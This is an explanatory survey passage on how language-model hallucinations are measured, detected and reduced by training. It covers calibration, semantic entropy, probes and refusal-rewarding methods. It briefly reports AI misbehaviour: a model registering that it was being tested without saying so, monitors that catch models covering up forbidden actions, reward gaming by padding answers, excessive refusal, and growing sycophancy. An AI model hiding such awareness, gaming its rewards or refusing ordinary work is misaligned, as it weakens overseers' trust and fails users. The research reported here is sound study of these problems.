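Confidence is easier to measure on multiple-choice questions than in free text, where an answer's probability is divided among many wordings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) therefore measures confidence over the meanings of answers. Base models were well calibrated on this measure, including some with under a billion weights. Of three versions of Mistral 7B, the one trained on preferences between answers was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the one trained only on example answers did better. The paper's explanation is that preference training, unlike ordinary prediction training, does not penalise misplaced probability. Its theory predicts good calibration only when a base model answers directly, without first reasoning step by step.

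Better models can also be better calibrated. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right only 55% of the time.

### Comparing the meanings of several answers

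Semantic entropy measures a model's uncertainty by whether its answers agree in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested it as a way to detect confabulations, their word for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that a different random choice would have produced a different answer.

The program samples several answers, typically about ten. A language model then compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "It was 1937" and "He got his doctorate in 1937" go in one group, and "1962" goes in another. The entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all the groups, where *p* is a group's share of the answers. The full method weights answers by the probabilities the model gave them, but a simpler version counts them equally.

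Here is how the simpler version would score four hypothetical sets of answers about the year of Leonard Schiff's doctorate, which was 1937.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 1937 every time, in ten wordings | 0 |
| 1962 five times, 1958 three times, 1937 twice | 1.03 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 |
| 1962 every time, in ten wordings | 0 |

If every answer used different words, entropy calculated over the wording alone would be 2.30 in all four cases. Grouping by meaning distinguishes the first case from the second and third, but not from the last, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

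Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for entropy calculated over the wording. Asking the model whether its own answer was true, as Kadavath and colleagues had done, scored 0.70. Semantic entropy easily detects errors like DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

Checking a long answer takes more work because the program has to split it into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to every question. With 40 claims, three questions per claim and three answers per question, that means 360 extra answers. A hospital might accept that much computation for a report on a patient, but it would be a lot for routine chat.

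### Reading the activity inside the network

A probe avoids the repeated sampling by using numbers the network has already calculated. At each token, the network represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, called its hidden activity. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers train these weights on statements already marked true or false, without changing the language model.

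Hadas Orgad and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes work better when they read the tokens that carry the answer, where information about whether the answer is correct is concentrated. In "Schiff received his doctorate in 1962", that means the year, not the full stop at the end, where some earlier researchers had looked. They could also predict what type of error a model was likely to make. When they sampled several answers to a question and used a probe to choose one, the probe sometimes selected a correct answer that the model rarely gave. So some errors come from how the model chooses what to write, even though its activity contains evidence for a better answer.

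That activity can also influence what the model writes. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) found directions in the activity that were associated with true statements, then pushed the activity along those directions while the Alpaca model was answering questions. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Pushing the activity should not have raised that share if the probes had only picked up an accidental pattern that played no part in producing the answers.

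Oscar Obeso and colleagues (2025) used probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers as the model wrote them. To train the probes, they had a language model with web search check the details in each answer and mark the made-up tokens. For Llama 3.3 70B, their detector reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Text written by one model was also useful for training detectors on another. This suggests that the signal depends partly on how familiar a detail is to the model reading it, not only on the process of writing it.

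A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 can still raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. If the scores for right and wrong details follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the right details will catch about 70% of the wrong ones. If 1% of 1,000 details are wrong, the detector catches seven of the ten errors but also flags 99 correct details, so only about one flag in fifteen is a real error. A reader who checked the 106 flagged details would still find seven errors, compared with about one in 106 details chosen at random. If 5% of the details were wrong, more than a quarter of the flags would be real errors.

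### Known and unknown names

Probes show that a signal exists but not how the network uses it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced one mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The researchers broke the model's activity into components called features, which each tend to respond to something recognisable, and followed how the features affected one another.

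Researchers found features in a language model that are active by default when someone asks it for a fact, and that lead it to decline the question. When the question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features respond to the known name and suppress the default ones, and the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger the known-name features, so the model says it cannot answer. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model stated that Batkin plays chess. This is good evidence that these features help determine whether the model guesses.

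The mechanism can go wrong when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. According to the researchers, recognising Karpathy's name was enough to turn off the refusal, even though the model could not supply a correct title. This matches Kandpal and colleagues' finding that a subject's fame is a poor guide to whether a model has learned a particular obscure fact about it.

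The default refusal comes from post-training, but it is useful only if the model can tell a familiar name like Jordan from an unfamiliar one like Batkin. Pretraining can supply that ability, because a familiar name helps predict the words that follow. The philosophers' account of how ChatGPT works leaves out this kind of internal difference, though the difference does not refute their claim that the model lacks any concern for truth.

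### Errors made with high certainty

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) warn that entropy methods "fail completely" on such errors. They suggest also measuring calibration. This can show that a model is wrong in 20% of the answers it gives with near certainty, but not which of those answers are wrong.

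Some of these errors happen even though the model can produce the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Adi Simhi and colleagues (2025) chose questions that models could answer correctly, changed the prompt, and found that the models then gave some wrong answers with high certainty. Like many of the wrong answers that Hu and colleagues found with TrapQA, these errors were not caused by a missing fact.

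Probes can miss confident errors too. Chi Seng Cheang and colleagues (2025) separated hallucinations that draw on what a model has learned about the subject from those that do not. One example of the first kind is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city he has strong ties to. The researchers found that the model recalls such errors in much the same way as correct facts, with overlapping hidden activity. Errors with no basis in the model's knowledge of the subject looked different and were much easier to detect. A reader might well have caught more of those errors unaided, because a city with no connection to Obama is a less plausible answer.

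The strongest current models may make a larger share of their remaining mistakes in this repeatable way. Kelly and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra missed almost the same easy questions however many times it tried. If it also gives the same wrong answer each time, sampling more answers will make that answer look more certain. Kelly and colleagues did not measure semantic entropy, so the size of the problem is unknown, but a score of 0.79 from 2024 is a poor guide to how well semantic entropy works on these models.

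### Detectors that fail on new material

A probe learns whatever distinguishes the true and false examples in its training set, which need not be truth. If most of the false examples mention obscure people, for instance, the probe can score well by detecting obscurity. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed in 2023 how easily this can happen. Probes that separated true from false statements failed when the researchers negated the statements, as in "Paris is not the capital of France", although a probe that tracked truth should have reversed its classification.

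Later detectors also have trouble with new tasks. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) notes that the signals Orgad and colleagues found do not carry over to every task, and reports that its own signal also depends on the task. The 2025 paper *Representation-Based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* tested leading methods on data unlike their training data and found that all of them performed close to guessing. Obeso's detectors did better, recognising wrong answers to mathematics problems after training only on names and similar details. A detector can work on some new tasks, but users can't assume it will work on theirs.

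Detection also depends on the type of error. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports AUROC scores near 0.5 for methods that compare a model's outputs on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. An error there is a departure from the document, so a model could repeat something from memory with complete confidence and still be wrong about what the document said. *PARALLAX* also examines whether high scores elsewhere result from how researchers built their tests. If a test pairs true answers written by people with false ones written by a model, a detector can succeed by recognising the style.

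Some probes seem to measure how familiar a sentence looks. In *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle* (2025), researchers took statements that probes could sort into true and false, then made changes that preserved their meaning and truth, such as rephrasing them or adding typing errors. In four families of models, the probes separated true from false less well as the wording became less like ordinary training text. Familiarity is a useful clue to truth, but it makes a well-known myth look true and a new discovery look doubtful.

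### Translating activity into words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, built by researchers at Anthropic, that describes a model's activity in ordinary language so that people can notice things they did not think to look for. The method starts with two copies of a language model. One turns the hidden activity at a given point into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

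While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the team used these descriptions to find cases in which the model's activity represented the situation as a test but its answer never mentioned this. They supported their case studies with other methods. These cases are clear examples of a model registering something and leaving it out of its answer, but the missing information was about the situation, not a doubtful fact. The descriptions also need to be checked, because a language model writes them and the training does not directly reward accurate explanations, so they can contain false statements.

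Anthropic has since put more effort into tools like this. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of its models, has shifted from seeking a complete account of those workings to safety work that can help within about 18 months. One reason is that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

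Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. As of December 2026, the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Anthropic uses the monitors mainly to detect misbehaviour, such as attempts to cover up forbidden actions, so their use is not evidence that it can find wrong dates in a biography. Lindsey's account shows that a leading developer considers internal activity informative enough to act on, but expects that it would miss things if it relied on that alone.

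### What remains of the bullshit argument

The evidence shows that true and false statements can be told apart inside a model, at least some of the time. Many errors, especially invented details about obscure subjects, are easier to detect there than in the text. But a user of an ordinary chatbot normally sees neither the probabilities nor a probe's score, so if the model states a doubtful year as flatly as a certain one, the reader gets no sign of the doubt.

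A politician who knows that a figure is doubtful is still a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense if its accuracy doesn't affect the decision to use it. A model with an internal signal of doubt that doesn't affect what it asserts resembles this politician more closely than a model with no signal would. The charge that models are indifferent to truth can therefore still hold after such a signal is found, as long as the charge is about whether the signal affects the answer.

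*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures how closely a model's assertions follow its internal probabilities. Its "Bullshit Index" is one minus the strength of the correlation between the probability a model internally assigns to a statement and whether it asserts that statement. A model whose assertions followed its internal probabilities would score near 0, and so would a consistent liar, whose assertions would reliably contradict them. A model whose assertions were unrelated to those probabilities would score 1. Training on human ratings was associated with higher scores and more statements that were true but misleading. The index is meaningful only if a model's internal probabilities are worth comparing with its assertions, so using it assumes that something inside the model tracks truth.

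*The Polite Liar* (2025) blames the same kind of training, arguing that it rewards satisfying people and creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". That goes too far, because raters can mark down statements they recognise as false, and a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems depends directly on truth. The argument is much stronger for claims that raters can't check. It also implies that the indifference results from what developers reward, which they can change by training models to voice their doubts.

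A model that reported every doubt it had would still state its high-certainty errors plainly, because its activity contains little or no sign of doubt about them. "Bullshit" is a poor word for these errors, since people who are careful about the truth also make mistakes they feel certain about. Readers can find such errors only by checking the model's claims against something outside the model.

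## Can training make errors rarer or easier to see?

Language models often have internal signs of uncertainty that don't appear in their answers. Training could reduce the resulting errors by teaching a model more facts, or by teaching it to withhold or flag statements it is likely to get wrong. For example, Galactica gave 1962 as the year of Leonard Schiff's doctorate. A model that had learned the correct year would write 1937, while a more careful model that hadn't learned it would omit the year or say it was unsure. Most methods researchers have tested since 2025 work mainly by making models more careful.

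### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues proved that a well-calibrated base model has to guess at some facts. They attribute the guesses that remain after post-training to the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a model can never gain by declining to answer. The same is true of a model that searches the web, because a wrong guess still loses no points when the search finds no answer.

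"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests of subjects such as graduate-level science, software repair and mathematics. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" could score lower than a "fair" answer that contains hallucinations.

They propose adding a confidence threshold, *t*, to the instructions of each test. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

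*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure then expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

Some exams for people deduct points for wrong answers, as India's engineering entrance exam does and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add two conditions. The instructions must state the threshold, because otherwise whether a cautious or a bold model scores best would depend on an unstated rule. The penalty must also apply in the main tests that developers compete on, since a few separate hallucination tests cannot outweigh hundreds that reward guessing.

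Kalai and colleagues use SimpleQA results to illustrate the problem. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. On 100 questions, ordinary scoring, which counts only right answers, puts o4-mini ahead by 24 points to 22. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, the scores become −51 for o4-mini and −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini, and if it loses 3 points, they become −201 and −56. The newer model leads at any penalty above about 0.04 points. But a model that declined every question would score zero and beat both at either the 1-point or 3-point penalty, so even gpt-5-thinking-mini was guessing too much for a user who wanted answers to be right at least half the time. The comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement, because the two models differ in much more than their willingness to decline.

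### Rewarding "I don't know"

Better evidence requires training the same model under different scoring rules. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *TruthRL* with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using factual questions with retrieved documents in the prompt. The model wrote several answers to each question, another language model graded them, and training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Right answers always scored 1 and wrong ones −1, while the score for declining to answer varied with the scoring rule.

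Suppose the group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know". If they all score −1, training doesn't favour any of them. If "I don't know" gets 0 instead, it outscores the wrong answers and training makes it more likely. But when the group also contains a right answer, that answer scores highest, which discourages the model from declining questions it can answer.

If declining to answer scores *a*, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2, which gives the thresholds in the table. The other figures come from the team's results on CRAG, the question set it used for training, with separate questions for testing.

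| Score for declining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The first row confirms the incentive argument, since a model that gained nothing by declining almost never declined. Raising the score for declining from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. The next increase removed more right answers than wrong ones, 6.1 points compared with 3.6. That is a good trade if an error is considered three times as bad as a right answer is good, but a poor one if the two are weighted equally.

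The rule does not guarantee that training will find the best strategy. A model that gets 10% of problems right early in training and earns 0.4 points for declining gains by declining everything, but then it makes no attempts from which it could learn to solve the problems. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* with a small network that could either solve a maze or walk to a safe square that was easy to reach. Reaching the goal earned 1 point. The network stopped using the safe square when that square earned 0.1, but soon went only there when it earned 0.3 or more. A language model trained on mathematics with standard methods also ended up declining every problem.

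Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − *c*) × ln(chance of a right answer) + *c* × ln(1 − chance of a wrong answer)

where *c*, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of caution. The first term falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model away from declining everything. The formula also produces a softer rule than a fixed threshold. Suppose a model gets a problem right half the time when it tries, and can change only how often it tries. With *c* at 0.8, the formula is highest when the model tries 40% of the time, which keeps its chance of a wrong answer at 20%.

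On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The model therefore declined at least 73% of the problems, and at most two thirds of the answers it gave were right. It had mostly learned to withhold bad solutions, which helps anyone who would otherwise have to check them.

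### Refusing too much

An older method, R-Tuning, teaches refusal by example. In the version that Wei and colleagues tested, the model tried each training question 256 times. If it never answered correctly, they trained it to imitate the response "I don't know."

Training a model to decline questions can make it decline far too often. After R-Tuning on CRAG, Llama declined 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. The same kind of training without any refusals also reduced accuracy, to 16.3%, so the model had probably become worse at mathematics as well as more reluctant to try. After training with the version of TruthRL that scored declining at 0, the model got 84.6% right and declined 2.7%.

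Refusal rates can also look reasonable on average but be wrong for a particular user. A model that declines a quarter of all questions might decline nearly everything about a small country's history while answering every question about film stars. Someone who needs the history would find the model of little use, even though its overall score had improved.

### Stating a confidence

A model could instead answer every question and say how sure it is, leaving the user to choose the threshold. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give an answer and a confidence, *q*, between 0 and 1. The reward was

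correctness − (*q* − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared gap is called the Brier score. A model with a 70% chance of being right expects a reward of 0.49 if it states 70% confidence, but only 0.40 if it claims to be certain. In general, honesty is the best policy and earns *p*² on average when the chance of being right is *p*. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also has a reason to pick the answer most likely to be right.

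Some other calibration scores would remove that second incentive. If the reward used the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, a model whose best answer had a 30% chance of being right would score about −0.31 points on average for giving that answer and stating 30% confidence. It could score zero by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The squared gap avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1, the value of a right answer.

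Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that each came with eight paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model had to recognise when its evidence was incomplete.

| Training and test | Right answers | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, same kind of question | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 |
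| Calibration reward, same kind of question | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 |
| Ordinary reward, six other tests | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward, six other tests | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |

Calibration improved a lot with almost no loss of accuracy, but on new subjects the model's stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

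Separability, as measured by AUROC, improved much less. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was useless for finding errors, but its answer-token probabilities already reached 0.72 on the same kind of question. So on familiar questions, the new reward mostly got the model to express doubt that was already reflected in those probabilities, and it didn't separate errors from correct answers any better than they had. On the other tests, stated confidence did better than the token probabilities, at 0.68 against 0.60.

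In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived the same reward from Kalai and colleagues' penalty. They first tried the penalty directly, putting a random threshold *t* in each training prompt and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) for each error. In early tests, the model declined to answer about as often whatever the threshold was, and it declined too often even when the prompt specified no penalty for errors. They then had the model state its confidence instead, and counted it as declining whenever that confidence was below the threshold. When they rescaled the penalty and averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1, they got exactly Damani and colleagues' formula.

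Their model had four billion weights and was trained on mathematics. On a hard mathematics test, counting only the answers above a threshold of stated confidence raised its ratio of right to wrong answers by a factor of about 2.2, averaged over all thresholds, compared with about 1.2 for GPT-5. These factors don't show which model ends up more reliable, because a strong model that starts with fewer errors has less to gain from declining to answer. On SimpleQA, which the training didn't cover, the model knew far fewer of the answers than Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but was about as well calibrated, so a model can learn to judge what it doesn't know without first becoming knowledgeable.

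### Fewer errors in long answers

A long answer can be right in some places and wrong in others, so a single score or refusal for the whole answer is too crude. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used an automatic checker during training that assessed each claim separately. They cut the checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, which made it practical to check every answer the model produced.

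The researchers first rewarded only the share of claims that the checker supported. They then tried adding rewards for the number of supported claims or for answers that another language model judged better than the original model's. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. A separate judge, GPT-4o, decided whether each new answer was better than the original.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Judge prefers new answer |
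|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | (50%) |
| Share supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share and number supported | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share supported and better answer | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The version with the best factual scores gave the worst answers because it had learned to add true but irrelevant statements. In an early run, a model with little information about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes stated his profession and then filled its answer with correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding better answers largely fixed this, and the number of unsupported claims still fell by half.

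That is a real reduction in errors, since the model also made more supported claims. But the answers still mixed supported and unsupported claims closely together, with nearly 11 unsupported claims among 40. The team did not have people check the results, and the checker that scored the final answers used the same basic procedure as the one that supplied the reward, though with different models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model writing claims that this kind of checker tends to accept.

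In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tried a much simpler reward on another small open model, Qwen3-8B. An answer earned 1 point if a checker found nothing in it that contradicted retrieved web pages, and 0 if it found even one contradiction. This reward strongly favors leaving out doubtful claims. Suppose an answer contains nine claims that are each 95% likely to be right and five that are each 50% likely. If the claims are independent, the whole answer has a 2% chance of being right. Without the five doubtful claims, it has a 63% chance.

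The model's biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The average biography therefore had about 16 fewer wrong claims, but more than a third of the remaining claims were still wrong.

On short questions about obscure subjects, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% after training, mainly because the model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions. When told to guess anyway, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not learned new facts or forgotten old ones.

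This method can also produce poor answers, because the model earns the same point for declining to answer as for answering correctly. The training limits this by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. When that penalty was too weak, the model gave very short, uninformative answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues also found that rewarding only the share of supported claims made answers vaguer and lowered their quality on a general test, in line with the 43.5% in the table above. When they used a general judge of quality as the only reward, errors in long answers increased. A judge that gives higher scores to detailed answers can reward false details, much as human raters can reward false answers that are persuasive.

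### Looking things up

Retrieval can supply facts the model lacks, as web access did for gpt-5-thinking's biographies. But Wei and colleagues found retrieval less reliable with weaker models when they ran the same four sets of questions with and without retrieved documents.

| Model | Right, without and with documents | Wrong, without and with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 22.7% → 38.6% | 61.4% → 46.5% |
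| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 32.1% → 37.7% | 53.1% → 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after TruthRL | 31.0% → 44.4% | 20.5% → 18.8% |

"Untrained" here means without the team's own training. With the documents, Qwen got more questions right and fewer wrong. Llama also got more right, but it got slightly more wrong because having them made it decline less often. Its wrong answers rose most, from 64.7% to 73.0%, on questions that require combining several facts. After TruthRL, the documents raised accuracy by 13 points and errors fell slightly. Retrieval therefore works well with training to decline, because retrieval supplies facts and the training discourages the model from answering when the documents don't contain them.

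Retrieval also changes the kind of error a reader has to look for. A model that works from memory may invent a date, while one that works from documents may attach a real date to the wrong event or rely on an outdated page. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang at Stanford checked four search engines that wrote answers with citations. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support their sentence. Those systems are old, but the problem is general, because a citation makes a sentence easier to check but also makes it look as though somebody has already checked it.

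Software can catch some of these errors before the user sees them. A program can look up every cited title in a library database and remove the ones that don't exist, which is roughly how Zhao and colleagues found invented references in scientific papers. Checking whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it is harder, because a person or another language model has to read both, and the model will also make mistakes.

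### Deleting claims until the rest is probably right

In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed a filter that splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score, and deletes those below a cutoff. They set the cutoff with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past results to give a mathematical guarantee about new ones.

Suppose people have checked 99 answers claim by claim. For each answer, the program finds the lowest cutoff that would have removed every wrong claim. It then uses the 90th lowest of these 99 cutoffs. If a new answer comes from the same source as the others, its lowest such cutoff is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. The chosen cutoff therefore has at least a 90% chance of removing every wrong claim from the new answer.

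The guarantee holds for any language model and any way of scoring claims, though bad scores make the filter delete more. If a model gave every claim the same confidence, the filter could reach its target only by deleting whole answers. On biographies, short questions and mathematics problems, Mohri and Hashimoto reached 80% to 90% correctness while keeping most of the original text.

The guarantee is an average, so reliability can differ widely between subjects. If half the questions are about famous people and half about obscure ones, a 90% guarantee could mean 99% for the first half and 81% for the second. Later in 2024, John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès raised both this problem and the number of good claims the filter deletes, and developed a version that adapts its guarantee to the question. The guarantee also fails if users start asking kinds of questions that differ from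 those in the checked sample.

### Marking doubtful claims one by one

Marking doubtful claims instead of filtering them out lets readers see them and decide whether to believe them. Researchers have built systems that mark individual claims in long answers, but nobody has shown that a model can learn to do this well enough for readers to trust every unmarked claim.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents CURE, the most direct attempt to make errors rarer or easier to see. The model first reasons about the question, then lists its claims with a confidence for each. A program drops the claims whose confidence is below a chosen cutoff, and the final answer shows the confidence beside each remaining claim.

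Liu and Wang first tried to train accuracy and calibration together with a single reward. As the model got better at the task, right claims increasingly outnumbered wrong ones, so it could easily score well by giving high confidence to everything. About 95% of its confidence scores ended up above 0.9. Liu and Wang therefore trained calibration separately, using pairs of answers that made the same claims with different confidence scores, and the model learned to prefer the answer whose scores were closer to the truth. They later rewarded correct claims but left confidence scores out of that reward so that the model would not unlearn its calibration.

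With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct claims rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. The marks were much less impressive, with an AUROC of about 0.67 on LongFact and on another set of difficult prompts. On biographies, their AUROC was 0.68, slightly below the 0.69 obtained from the original model's token probabilities.

Suppose 98 of 1,000 claims are wrong, which is LongFact's error rate. If confidence in right and wrong claims follows two bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.67 means that a cutoff that flags 10% of the right claims, or about 90, will flag only 25 of the wrong ones and miss the other 73. Obeso and colleagues' probes scored considerably higher, at 0.90, but they are separate detectors, and their scores don't appear in the text unless a developer displays them.

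Wu and colleagues also had their model mark individual steps in its mathematics solutions. They had no labels for which steps were right, so they trained the model to do this using only whether the final answer was correct. Dropping marked steps raised the ratio of right to wrong steps by about 20%, compared with 2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Declining whole solutions had more than doubled the ratio of right to wrong answers. The two ratios count different things, but the gap suggests that it is much easier to tell that a solution has probably failed than to find where it went wrong.

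Ordinary readers may prefer confidence expressed in words rather than numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a confidence score for each sentence, then had another language model turn the scores into phrases that express the right amount of doubt. During training, a model earned extra reward for predicting how well its stated confidences would match its actual uncertainty. Because the rewriting is a separate step, a developer can change the style for doctors or schoolchildren without retraining the model. People preferred the results to the strongest alternative 96% of the time, on average, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

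But this training mainly targets the model's consistency, not the truth. The researchers estimate a model's real uncertainty from the agreement between several sampled answers, so their method, like semantic entropy, misses errors that the model repeats consistently. A smaller reward for matching confidence to accuracy helps, but if a model gives the same wrong year every time, the training still mostly rewards it for stating that year with confidence.

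## What has happened to the known errors since 2022?

Much of the research on training away errors used small open models. Repeating old experiments on new models can show what has changed in the models people use. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, did this for 50 widely cited findings about language models. They tested 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. Some were small, and some had weights that anyone can download.

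| Verdict by September 2026 | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing references, giving up correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Hallucinating on niche subjects, inventing software package names, failing two-hop questions |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgment |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Praising whatever the user prefers, favouring one's own output as a judge, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

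### How a finding expires

For each finding, Queen and Zou repeated the original paper's experiment on the newer models and compared the results. A relative effect of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it has disappeared. They then fitted a trend line to the relative effects by model release date and read off its value on 30 September 2026. A finding counts as expired if that value is 0.2 or less.

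An expired error can still be common. Suppose a paper found an error in half of a model's answers, and the relative effect is the new error rate divided by the old one. The finding expires when the trend reaches 10%, but most people would still consider an error in every tenth answer a serious fault.

The trend also hides differences between models. If nine new models never made the error and a tenth made it as often as the original model did, the average effect would be 0.1. The finding would have expired, but the tenth model's users would see no improvement. One expired finding, that models prefer abstracts written by AI, has reversed in the fitted trend.

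Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026), writing in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that expired findings lasted an average of about 16 months after publication. The shortest-lived finding, that models reasoned too long about simple arithmetic, expired after a month and a half. A tendency to describe Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years. The 16-month average leaves out the 28 findings that have not expired, so it understates how long a typical finding lasts. Gubailovsky also reports that about 60% of the failings were still noticeable two years after publication. The study's newest findings date from late 2025 and have had only about a year to expire.

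### Invented references

In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews, then looked for every work it cited. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references, and GPT-4 invented 18%. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented references, though some models still do. Turner (2026), in a blog post about the study, puts the rate of invented references for the best current models at or near zero.

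This is good news, since invented references are probably language models' best-known error. It fits Kalai and Vempala's view that models need not hallucinate about titles that appear in many places. Facts about niche subjects appear less often, and hallucinations about them have only weakened. But a simpler explanation for the same pattern is that invented references are embarrassing and a program can check for them, so developers had both a reason and a way to train against them.

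Walters and Wilder found substantive errors, such as a wrong date or journal, in 43% of GPT-3.5's references to works that did exist. A model might also cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in it. These errors won't necessarily disappear at the same rate as invented titles.

### Errors that weakened and habits that grew

Several of the findings that have weakened but not disappeared involve errors about facts. One is that models struggle with two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, such as who wrote a novel and where that person was born. Another is the "reversal curse", a failure to use a fact in the opposite direction. In the best-known example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but often failed when asked who her son was. Models also invent names for software packages, and an attacker can publish malicious software under a name that models tend to make up, which puts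 programmers at risk.

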